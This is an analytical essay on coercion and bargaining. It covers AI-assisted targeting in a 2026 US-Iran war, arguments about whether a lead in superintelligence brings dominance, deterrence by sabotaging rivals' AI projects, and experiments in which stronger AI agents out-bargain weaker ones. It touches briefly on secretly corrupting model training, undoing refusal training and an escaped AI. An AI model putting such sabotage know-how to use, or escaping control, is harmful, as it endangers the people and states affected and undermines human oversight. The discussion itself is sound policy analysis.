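On the first day, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. American officials have told several news organisations that the United States was involved. Reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its own findings. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to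 check each proposed target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on preventing civilian deaths, said such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can make these errors happen faster.

By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that he had few targets left on his list. Finding targets faster no longer helped much, and Iran had still not given in.

### The death of Ali Khamenei

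The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and several other senior officials. His son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March. Killing Khamenei gave the United States no control over his successor, whereas Pizarro had captured the Inca emperor alive and given orders through him for months.

Iran had prepared for an attack on its leaders. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) traces these plans to a 2005 doctrine called mosaic defence, which spreads command among many units so that they can keep fighting if their leaders are killed. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said his country had spent two decades studying American defeats in neighbouring countries.

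### The Strait of Hormuz

Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow channel between Iran and Oman. Iran responded to the first strikes by warning ships to stay out of the strait, and it later attacked some that came anyway. It also fired thousands of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both American partners. The warnings and attacks caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record and raised prices around the world.

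Iran could do this without defeating the American navy, by making shipowners and crews think that a voyage was too dangerous. The United States began bombing Iranian boats and drones along the strait on 19 March, but even if it destroyed most of them, a few successful attacks a week could still keep ships away. In Fearon's model, Iran had little chance of winning but could make the war more costly for its opponents.

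Better planning might have weakened this leverage. The American military had recognised for decades that Iran might close the strait, but two officials familiar with the early planning said the American government underestimated Iran's willingness to do so. They said the government could probably have prevented the closure by having ships in place from the start.

The war also hurt President Trump politically at home. The Pentagon estimated in November that it had cost $48.3 billion, less than 0.2 percent of annual American GDP. Voters noticed the price of fuel much more. On 3 November Trump's Republican Party lost control of Congress, and both he and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed. Other issues also influenced the election, so nobody can say exactly how many seats the party lost because of the war.

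### Truces and failed agreements

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April | A two-week ceasefire begins |
| 12–13 April | Talks in Islamabad fail, and the United States starts a naval blockade of Iran |
| 21 April | The United States announces an open-ended ceasefire |
| 17 June | Both sides sign a memorandum to end the war and lift the two blockades |
| 21–28 June | Iran announces that it has closed the strait again; the two sides exchange strikes, then agree to stop |
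| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses after Iran attacks merchant ships, and American strikes resume |
| August | The memorandum has expired, and mediators concentrate on reopening the strait |
| September | Iran announces seven conditions; talks at the United Nations bring no agreement |

The June memorandum did not settle who controlled the Strait of Hormuz. Iran claimed sovereignty over it and wanted to charge tolls. IANS's *Hormuz truce holds as US, Iran resume talks* (2026) reported that at the end of June the two governments had stopped shooting but still disagreed about who had authority there. In July the United States wanted Iran to promise publicly not to attack ships and to let them pass without tolls, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026).

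In late August a Qatari envoy pressed Iran to respect freedom of navigation. Iran agreed to list its conditions for restoring normal traffic, Elwelly and Alashray reported in *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). By then Trump had lost interest in reviving the June deal on its original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

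Iran has not published the full list of its seven conditions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Pezeshkian Wants a "Peaceful Solution"* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report, reconstructs the list from officials' statements: an end to the war on all fronts, relief from sanctions, the release of frozen assets, an end to the blockade, guarantees against further attacks, compensation, and new arrangements for the strait.

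*Breakthrough*, in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, describes a timetable offered by Araghchi. The United States would fulfil its commitments on the first day, and on the second Iran would open the strait and begin talks on a final agreement. An earlier version took seven days, and Araghchi said the whole exchange could take as little as two hours, but in every version the United States goes first. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over the order of steps in the Baruch Plan.

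Each side has reason to distrust the other. Trump withdrew from an earlier nuclear agreement in 2018 even though Iran was complying with it, and in February 2026 he attacked Iran while talks were under way. Iran was attacking ships again three weeks after it signed the June memorandum. Iran's demand for guarantees is an attempt to solve this commitment problem, but it is hard to see what guarantee an American president could give that a later one could not break.

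Distrust may be only part of the explanation. The United States could restart a blockade within days, and Iran could close the strait again just as quickly, so neither would lose much by making the first concession. Each government also seems to think it can outlast the other, or wants its opponent to believe so. In Fearon's model, such a disagreement can keep a war going even when both sides would prefer a deal.

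### Claims of victory

Shuker and Milburn wrote on 14 July that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". They pointed out that Iran was collecting tolls in the strait, that its influence in Iraq was growing, and that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had sent delegations to Khamenei's funeral even though Iran had fired missiles at them. But the ceasefire had collapsed six days before they published, and Iran's position did not keep improving.

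Iran could refuse American terms but could not make the United States accept its own. On 4 December the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven conditions. The United States had not met them, and its forces had turned back or redirected 163 ships, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The American military said in November that the blockade had kept Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that Iran had still got about $1 billion worth past the blockade.

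Trump has declared victory many times. On 3 December he wrote that the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran" and could end the war very quickly. He has also said he no longer needs a deal. His government says shipping lanes are safe and that oil exports from the Gulf have recovered.

The shipping data do not support the first of these claims. Kpler, a shipping analysis firm cited by CBS News, counted at least 19 attacks on vessels in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November and said attacks were at their highest level since May. Standart reports that traffic in the week to 18 November was about 65 percent below its prewar level. Oil exports could have recovered more than shipping did, because some Gulf oil reaches ports outside the strait by pipeline. But oil prices were still more than 30 percent higher than before the war.

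Iran also exaggerates. It claims almost daily that ships have hit mines, but it rarely offers evidence.

On 4 December Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to strike Iran again once it had a new government, which suggests that he did not consider the matter settled either. Qatar and Pakistan were still passing messages between the two sides, but there had been no breakthrough for months.

### Why the strikes did not bring a settlement

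One explanation is that the technology worked but could not deliver what the politicians wanted. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended. Feldstein said the systems were meant to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees the war as another failure of strategic air power, which tries to win wars by bombing an enemy's country.

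In Schelling's terms, the attackers could destroy things without Iran's consent, but ships could not sail safely unless Iran chose to let them. Even an accurate list of 13,000 targets does not show how to get a government to make that choice. The war does not prove that air power can never achieve such aims, because the American government might have done better with the same weapons if it had put ships in the strait first.

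Another explanation is that the attackers had no clear aim. American officials variously said they wanted to change Iran's government, stop it from getting a nuclear weapon, respond to its massacre of protesters, and take its oil and gas. Later they concentrated on nuclear talks and reopening the strait. According to Shuker and Milburn, Israel wanted to destroy the nuclear programme and Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, while the United States was more interested in weakening Iran's forces and cutting off its support for such groups.

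Changing aims make coercion harder, because the other side has to know what it can do to end the punishment. If Iran's leaders thought the real aim was to remove them, they had little reason to offer concessions on anything else. Unclear aims also make it easier to claim success. In *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, Turse (2026) argued in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals.

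On a more favourable view, force improved the attackers' bargaining position even though it did not win the war. Iran lost its leader and much of its conventional military strength, and the blockade has cost it far more revenue than it can easily replace. *Fighting While Talking* (Curlee and Tabatabai, 2026) described the war in August as having entered a bargaining phase in which the parties often negotiate through military action rather than through diplomats. On this view, the strikes and the blockade may have pushed Iran to sign the June memorandum.

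Force clearly weakened Iran's military. It did not improve American terms on shipping, because in July the United States was asking for free passage through the strait, which ships already had in February. Its effect on nuclear terms can't be fairly judged without a final agreement to compare with what Iran was offering before the war, and none exists. The first two explanations fit the evidence better so far, and both could be true.

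### Why strong countries lose to weak ones

Strong countries failed against weak ones long before anyone used AI to choose targets. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack argued that this happens because the two sides have different stakes. The weak side may be fighting for its survival, but the strong side usually isn't, so the strong side's people have less reason to accept losses. As the war drags on, frustrated voters in a democracy, or rival elites in a dictatorship, make the strong side's leaders give up. Mack used this argument to explain the American withdrawal from Vietnam.

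Much of Mack's argument fits the war against Iran. The United States could easily afford $48.3 billion, but the war was unpopular and Americans were not fighting for their country's survival, while Iran's rulers were fighting for theirs. But the argument does not yet explain the outcome, since the United States had not withdrawn by early December.

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) argued against Mack that strong countries often persuade themselves that distant wars are vital. Britain, for example, fought two small republics in South Africa because it believed that losing control there would endanger the sea route to India, and with it the empire. Mack's argument also does not explain why some unequal wars end quickly, or why weak sides have won more often over time.

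Arreguín-Toft examined wars between 1800 and 1998. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's result because strong countries usually have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as unequal if the stronger side's figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was about 50 to 1.

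Weak sides won nearly 30 percent of these wars. Their success rate rose from roughly one in eight in 1800–1849 to about half in 1950–1998, with the biggest increase in the last period.

Arreguín-Toft explained the results by comparing strategies. In a direct strategy, a side tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from taking territory. In an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, it tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The strong side won 76 percent of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63 percent of the time when they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.86 years on average compared with 2.69, which gave the strong side's public more time to lose patience.

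After 1945 the major powers prepared for tank battles in Europe, while many rebel movements copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaign in China. The share of unequal wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from 5.9 percent in 1800–1849 to 22.2 percent in 1950–1998.

The change in strategies can explain only part of the trend. If weak sides win 24 percent of wars in which both sides use the same approach and 63 percent of wars in which they use opposite approaches, the change would raise their overall success rate from about 26 percent to about 33 percent, far less than the actual increase. Arreguín-Toft mentions other possible causes, including the spread of modern small arms and the rise of nationalism, both of which would make occupation more difficult.

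His theory gives no clear prediction for Iran. The United States first attacked Iranian forces directly, while Iran avoided an even fight and put pressure on oil markets and American voters. Under the theory, these opposite approaches should give Iran the advantage. But a blockade is an indirect strategy, and by November the American blockade was the main form of pressure. If both sides are now trying to wear down each other's will, the stronger one should have the advantage. Nine months is also much shorter than the average war of either kind.

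Arreguín-Toft's data also leave out technology. Using rough figures of 340 million people and 1.3 million active troops for the United States, and 90 million people and 600,000 troops for Iran, his ratio is only about 4 to 1. Adding Israel brings it closer to 5 to 1, but the war would count as unequal only if the ratio were above that. The American advantage in 2026 came mostly from aircraft, missiles, intelligence and software. According to the publisher's summary of his later book, Arreguín-Toft found that his pattern held regardless of weapons technology, but none of the wars in his 2001 study involved AI-assisted targeting.

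He also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. By that rule, the United States counted as defeated in early December only because the war was still going on, although a later settlement could look different.

### The three test questions

The United States and Israel were able to destroy most of the targets they chose and kill Iran's leader, with losses they could bear. These attacks could not change Iran's government or make the Strait of Hormuz safe. A large ground invasion might have achieved more, but they did not attempt one.

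The United States could not keep the strait fully open without Iran's cooperation. Naval escorts helped some tankers through, but traffic remained far below normal. The United States needed much less cooperation to maintain its own blockade, although some Iranian oil still got past.

Negotiation stopped most of the fighting for several weeks at a time and briefly produced an agreement to lift both blockades, but it had not brought a lasting settlement by early December. Institutional limits had even less effect on the decision to fight. Congress had not ended the war, and voters could not express their disapproval in an election until the war had lasted eight months. The new Congress takes office in January 2027 and could refuse to fund further fighting.

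## A possible American or Chinese lead in advanced AI

AI helped American commanders find targets in Iran faster, but it did not give them a weapon that Iran could not counter. Some writers think the first country to build superintelligence could overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Nobody has built superintelligence, so the evidence for and against this projection comes from older technologies, today's AI industry and models of bargaining.

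### From faster research to military dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its main statements include *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the strategy paper by Hendrycks and colleagues.

The argument begins with AI systems taking over most AI research. Human researchers would then no longer limit the pace of research, and AI might also help relieve any shortages of chips or electricity. Better AI would build still better AI, which many writers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the role of coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of this.

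In a rapid intelligence explosion, a short lead becomes a large one, for the reason Bostrom gave. Aschenbrenner thought that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in that case.

The leading country would use its AI to develop weapons and defences. Aschenbrenner mentioned superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He expected armed forces without superintelligence to be "hopelessly outclassed" within years, even if they had nuclear weapons. The leading country could then shut down every other country's AI programme, by threat or force, which would make its lead permanent.

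Aschenbrenner still left room for diplomacy. Once it was clear the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on building their own. He expected them to agree because they would have no other option. This is closer to terms of surrender than a bargain, and the weaker countries would have no way to enforce the American promise.

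### Does a short lead grow?

Fast progress alone does not make a lead grow. Suppose the leader's AI scores 110 on some measure of research ability and the follower's scores 100. If both scores double in a year, they reach 220 and 200. The gap grows from 10 points to 20, but the leader is still only 10 percent ahead, and the follower is still the same number of weeks behind.

The relative lead widens only if better AI also raises the growth rate. Suppose the leader starts with a score of 110 and the follower with 100, and each score grows every year by a percentage equal to the score itself. The leader's 10 percent lead then widens to about 16 percent after one year and 27 percent after two. But if improvements get harder to find, and each side adds 100 points a year, the lead shrinks to 5 percent after the first year.

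Nobody knows which of these patterns AI research would follow. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite an argument that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than pushing ahead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at all mental work.) They add that improvements in algorithms might not slow in the same way.

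So far, no developer has run away with the lead. In recent years the leading companies have often overtaken one another with new models.

This record may not predict what would happen during an intelligence explosion. Human researchers still did much of the work in those years, and they could learn from rivals' products and publications. In an explosion, the most valuable research tool might be a model that the leader kept to itself. If AI improved faster, the same lead in time would also mean a larger gap in capability. And when two American companies take turns in first place, the American lead over China can stay the same or grow.

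### Weapons still need factories

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability very suddenly and defeated existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. If the improvement were gradual, other countries could start their own projects and keep up, or interfere before the leader finished.

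Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly suggest that a leader only slightly ahead might not dominate anyone, however advanced its AI was. If AI came in numbered levels, an advantage might require a large gap, such as having level 30 while a rival had level 15. People who favour a race seem to imagine instead that there is some level at which AI defeats anyone even one level behind.

Turning better AI into military power could also take a long time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, a country needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast it can make them. Drexler's self-copying factories, which nobody has built yet, would remove this limit.

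Slow production is a weaker objection to cyberweapons, since software does not have to be manufactured. The leading country might be able to switch off a rival's power grid years before it could build a billion drones. The attack could do enormous damage, but it would not put soldiers or robots in the rival's cities, and the rival might still be able to launch its missiles.

### Threats to the second strike

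Hendrycks and colleagues make an important distinction between subnuclear dominance and a strategic monopoly. Their examples of weapons that could give a country subnuclear dominance include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure, and devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. A strategic monopoly would require finding and destroying the weapons that a rival keeps for retaliation, or stopping them in flight. AI might locate every mobile missile launcher on land, or make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide. Missile defences would then have to stop any weapons that survived.

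A missile defence would have to stop almost every warhead to succeed. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to risk losing a major city. Suppose a rival launches 300 warheads and the defence has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average three would get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be only about 5 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a defence that misses no more than about one warhead in 5,800.

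Combining several weapons makes the task easier. If a surprise attack first destroyed 95 percent of the warheads, only 15 would be left, and the same defence would have an 86 percent chance of stopping all of them. But the attacker would still face a 14 percent chance of losing at least one city, and it could not rehearse the attack to check its estimates.

Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could also make nuclear weapons harder to destroy in some respects. But they warn against confidence in either direction, comparing humans who speculate about superintelligent weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

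A country that led in advanced AI could gain a lot even without a strategic monopoly. Nuclear threats are hard to believe over a tariff or a fishing dispute, so a country that dominated below the nuclear level might take away much of a nuclear rival's leverage in ordinary disagreements, even though the rival could still defend its survival.

The fear of losing a second-strike capability is dangerous even if it is mistaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect nuclear powers that doubt their weapons are safe from attack to prepare for faster launches and to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. AI could also shorten the time for decisions, leaving leaders less time to speak by telephone.

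### Theft and sabotage

A country that is falling behind can try to steal the leader's technology. An AI model is a set of files, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believed in 2025 that AI companies could not protect those files from a determined state. They cite a five-level security scale whose top level would stop the highest-priority operations of well-resourced governments. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, which requires no break-in.

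If the country that is behind steals a model, it gets only the version that existed at the time. To keep up, it also needs the skill to improve the model and the chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend both on how good a country's AI is and on how many chips it has. If two countries had the same model but one had five times as many chips, that country could run about five times as many copies.

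A rival could instead try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project. They might first secretly corrupt the training of a model, then attack data centres if necessary. No state would try, because it would expect to be sabotaged. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the major AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

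Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, sabotage has to stop an AI project before it succeeds. The saboteur therefore needs to know which project is dangerous and when to act. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project.

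Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detection. They argue that inspectors could verify an agreement to ban superintelligence, because a project to build it would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. This argument is hard to reconcile with today's industry, where companies that aim to build superintelligence also sell their models to the public. If a dangerous project looks like a commercial one, both deterrence and arms control become harder.

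Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely risky. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China doing this to stop activity that seems harmless, especially while their leaders can dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked. The danger would be greater if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Katzke and Futerman think a state might then risk a limited strike with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the war would stay small. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

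### A worked example of preventive war

Fearon's commitment problem explains why a declining side might attack without being threatened. Suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 1 in each of three periods, and A is about to gain a large lead in AI. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning all three prizes. If it waits, its chance of winning a war falls to 5 percent. Fighting reduces B's total by 0.2.

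B can expect half of 3, minus 0.2, or 1.3, from fighting now. If there is peace, A can offer B the whole of the first prize, which is worth 1. But in the second period B could expect only 5 percent of the remaining 2, minus 0.2, from a war. That is less than zero, so A can take everything from then on. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B, which is less than 1.3, so B attacks.

Now suppose A can make a binding promise to leave B 0.2 in each later period. B gets 1 now and 0.4 later, for a total of 1.4, so it prefers peace. A gets 1.6, whereas it would expect 1.5 from a war, minus its losses from fighting, so the promise benefits both sides. B prefers peace only if A promises it more than 0.15 in each later period.

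The result also depends on how much damage war would do to B. If the damage exceeded 0.5, perhaps because A might retaliate with nuclear weapons, B would not attack even without a promise. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about preventive war for this reason. A limited strike is tempting because it seems to keep the damage low, but if it escalated, B could lose far more than the prizes were worth.

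B's decision also depends on how likely it thinks the power shift is. If B expected to receive half of each later prize without a shift, it would keep the peace as long as it put the chance of a shift below 70 percent. Convincing evidence of an intelligence explosion could push B's estimate above that threshold, while evidence that the leader's progress was slower than a rival had feared might reassure that rival.

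### Promises of restraint

The difficult part is making a promise of restraint binding. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They see this as in the United States' own interest, since a preventive war would be terrible for it too.

Destroying some of its own wealth to prove its good faith would not solve A's problem by itself. A peaceful A might do this, but an aggressive A would have even more reason to, because avoiding war now would let it take everything later. A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, but it has to be larger than what A gains by breaking it, which in the example is 0.2 in each later period.

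Loss of reputation could be a penalty for breaking a promise, but American voters might not punish a president who broke one to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries would have little power to punish a state that already dominated them. Patell and Guest also discuss escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. This would work only if the United States could not overpower whoever held the assets, and if the assets were worth more to it than domination.

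Intentions also change. A new president could abandon the promise, or the same president might become more ambitious once domination was within reach. Iran has a similar reason to doubt American guarantees, though far less is at stake.

The surest solution would be to make domination impossible. American companies could build AI that lacked the abilities needed for it or that refused to help attack another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and people with access to a model's files can easily undo much of the training that makes it refuse. Rivals would also need to know that no secret models existed and that approved ones would not help build less restrained successors. Even an AI that never designed weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could use to build them.

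Patell and Guest think that several weaker measures together might be enough, because rivals are unlikely to be certain about either American capabilities or American intentions. In the worked example, B does not attack if it thinks there is more than a 75 percent chance that A will keep its promise of 0.2 in each later period, because peace is then worth more than 1.3. B might also settle for a promise that lasts only until it can catch up.

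### Does racing pay?

Restraint by a leader helps only if one country takes the lead, and both could instead choose not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to present the usual case for racing. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

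Katzke and Futerman argue that a race increases the risk of nuclear war, misuse and loss of control over AI, so the payoff when both countries race should be 1 at most. This alone does not change the choice, because a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They also question the payoff of 4 for racing alone. A country that did so could still provoke an attack or lose control of its AI, and whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to seize power at home. If these dangers reduced the payoff from 4 to 2, each country would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and inspections could provide that trust.

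Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes more bleakly that once a race has begun, the size of a shared disaster gives neither country a reason to wait. Suppose whoever deploys AGI first has a 70 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1 and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster worth −10 to each country. A country that deploys first can expect 0.7 minus 3, or −2.3. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −3. Deploying is better by 0.7, and would be better by the same amount if the disaster were worth −100, because each country faces the same risk of disaster whichever one deploys.

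The argument assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk. If one country's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, or if waiting allows someone to make the AI safer, the size of the disaster matters again. Tan acknowledges other research in which restraint can be stable when countries choose before a race begins. He also proposes sharing the winner's gains and making developers liable for unsafe deployment. Sharing the gains works much like A's promise to B, and someone must enforce it after the race is won.

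It is unclear whether the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to do so, although President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. If the United States races because it wrongly believes China is racing, it may give China a reason to start.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. The White House said the talks would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the next presidential meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to avoid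 misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. He expected the two sides to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

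China's public account is compatible with Bessent's but less specific. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a plan to map out further steps towards "strategic stability".

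The agreement does not address the commitment problem, because a country with a decisive lead could still attack with a human approving every strike. Human involvement may also be a weak safeguard against accidents if operators have very little time to check what the software proposes, as in the Iran war. The incident channel might be more useful, because a call could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI or a criminal's cyberattack for an act of war by the other.

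Competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent through data centres abroad, and China objected. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. He also claimed that China was probably many years behind in chips, though he was defending the American restrictions at the time. At the summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

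Patell and Guest regard private assurances as weak evidence of intentions because a government can give them just as easily when it doesn't mean them. They still think regular talks can help governments notice when a rival is becoming alarmed and work toward promises that are harder to break. The US–China dialogue has so far produced private assurances, and it may also have given the two governments a place to negotiate firmer promises.

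### The three test questions

Any claim about what a lead in AI would let a country do is a forecast. The leading country would probably have to be able to defeat a nuclear-armed rival's second strike to take what it wanted from that rival without unbearable losses. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be much more exposed, and the leading country might be able to defeat them using only non-nuclear weapons.

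The leading country could keep and use its gains without local cooperation only if machines could replace officials, workers and occupying troops. Advanced AI makes this more plausible than it was for Spain or Britain, but the country would need robots and a secure supply of chips as well as better software. A war over Taiwan could destroy the factories that make many of those chips.

Negotiation would be most likely to succeed before one side gained a decisive lead, while each could still penalize the other and inspect its projects. Afterwards, the weaker side would depend mostly on the stronger side's restraint. The 2026 talks took place before either side had such a lead, but they have not visibly changed how fast either country develops AI.

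## Experiments in which a stronger AI bargains with a weaker one

Researchers cannot yet test how a country with a decisive lead in AI would negotiate, but they can have AI models bargain with one another and give one side a better model. The models act as agents, making and accepting offers on behalf of a person or a firm. The stronger side has no weapons and the weaker side can refuse, so any advantage has to come from bargaining skill.

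### An office market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company ran in December 2025 among 69 of its employees in San Francisco. The company's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their AI agent should behave. The agents, with $100 each to spend, then traded on the company's messaging system. Once trading began, nobody could intervene or veto a deal.

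Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents used Opus, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

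The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus represented the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical sale. In one case Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities, so the price gaps may be somewhat overstated.

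Afterwards the employees saw their results from all four markets, without knowing which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three.

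These ratings are limited evidence that people couldn't see their disadvantage. Twenty-eight people are too few to reveal a moderate preference reliably, and someone might sensibly prefer a better item to a better price. An average near 4 could also combine deals that people thought unfair in opposite directions. Still, the people with Haiku could not have learned from these ratings that they were getting worse prices.

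Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on what sellers received. They also had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid.

### A larger share or a larger total

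When two sides negotiate only over price, one side gains whatever the other loses. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of negotiation in *The Automated but Risky Game*, using nine models that haggled over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

One experiment measured how much money users lose when a weak model bargains for them, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Compared with the prices DeepSeek-R1 reached when bargaining against itself, weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more. Weak sellers received 9.5 percent less on average, and GPT-3.5 received 14 percent less. Buyers probably lost less because even a strong buyer got only about 6 percent off the list price, so a weak one had little discount to lose.

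A seller's profit would fall by a much larger percentage than the price. If a product costs the seller $80 and sells for $94 when both agents are strong, a price 9.5 percent lower is about $85, which cuts the profit from $14 to about $5.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested deals that can create value as well as divide it. In their game, a seller and a buyer agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer will resell the goods but does not know exactly how many customers will want them. If it orders too many, some go unsold; if too few, it misses sales. The quantity determines how much profit there is to share, and the payment determines how that profit is split. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 of these negotiations.

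When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the three companies' strongest models achieved 98.9 percent of the greatest possible joint profit, and their weakest achieved 91.0 percent. The strongest models also took longer to agree. When Liang and Xu counted each extra round of offers as a loss, the advantage disappeared and both groups captured about 65 percent. They treat this as a stress test, since a round between AI agents takes only seconds. When delay matters little, better agents on both sides can make both users richer.

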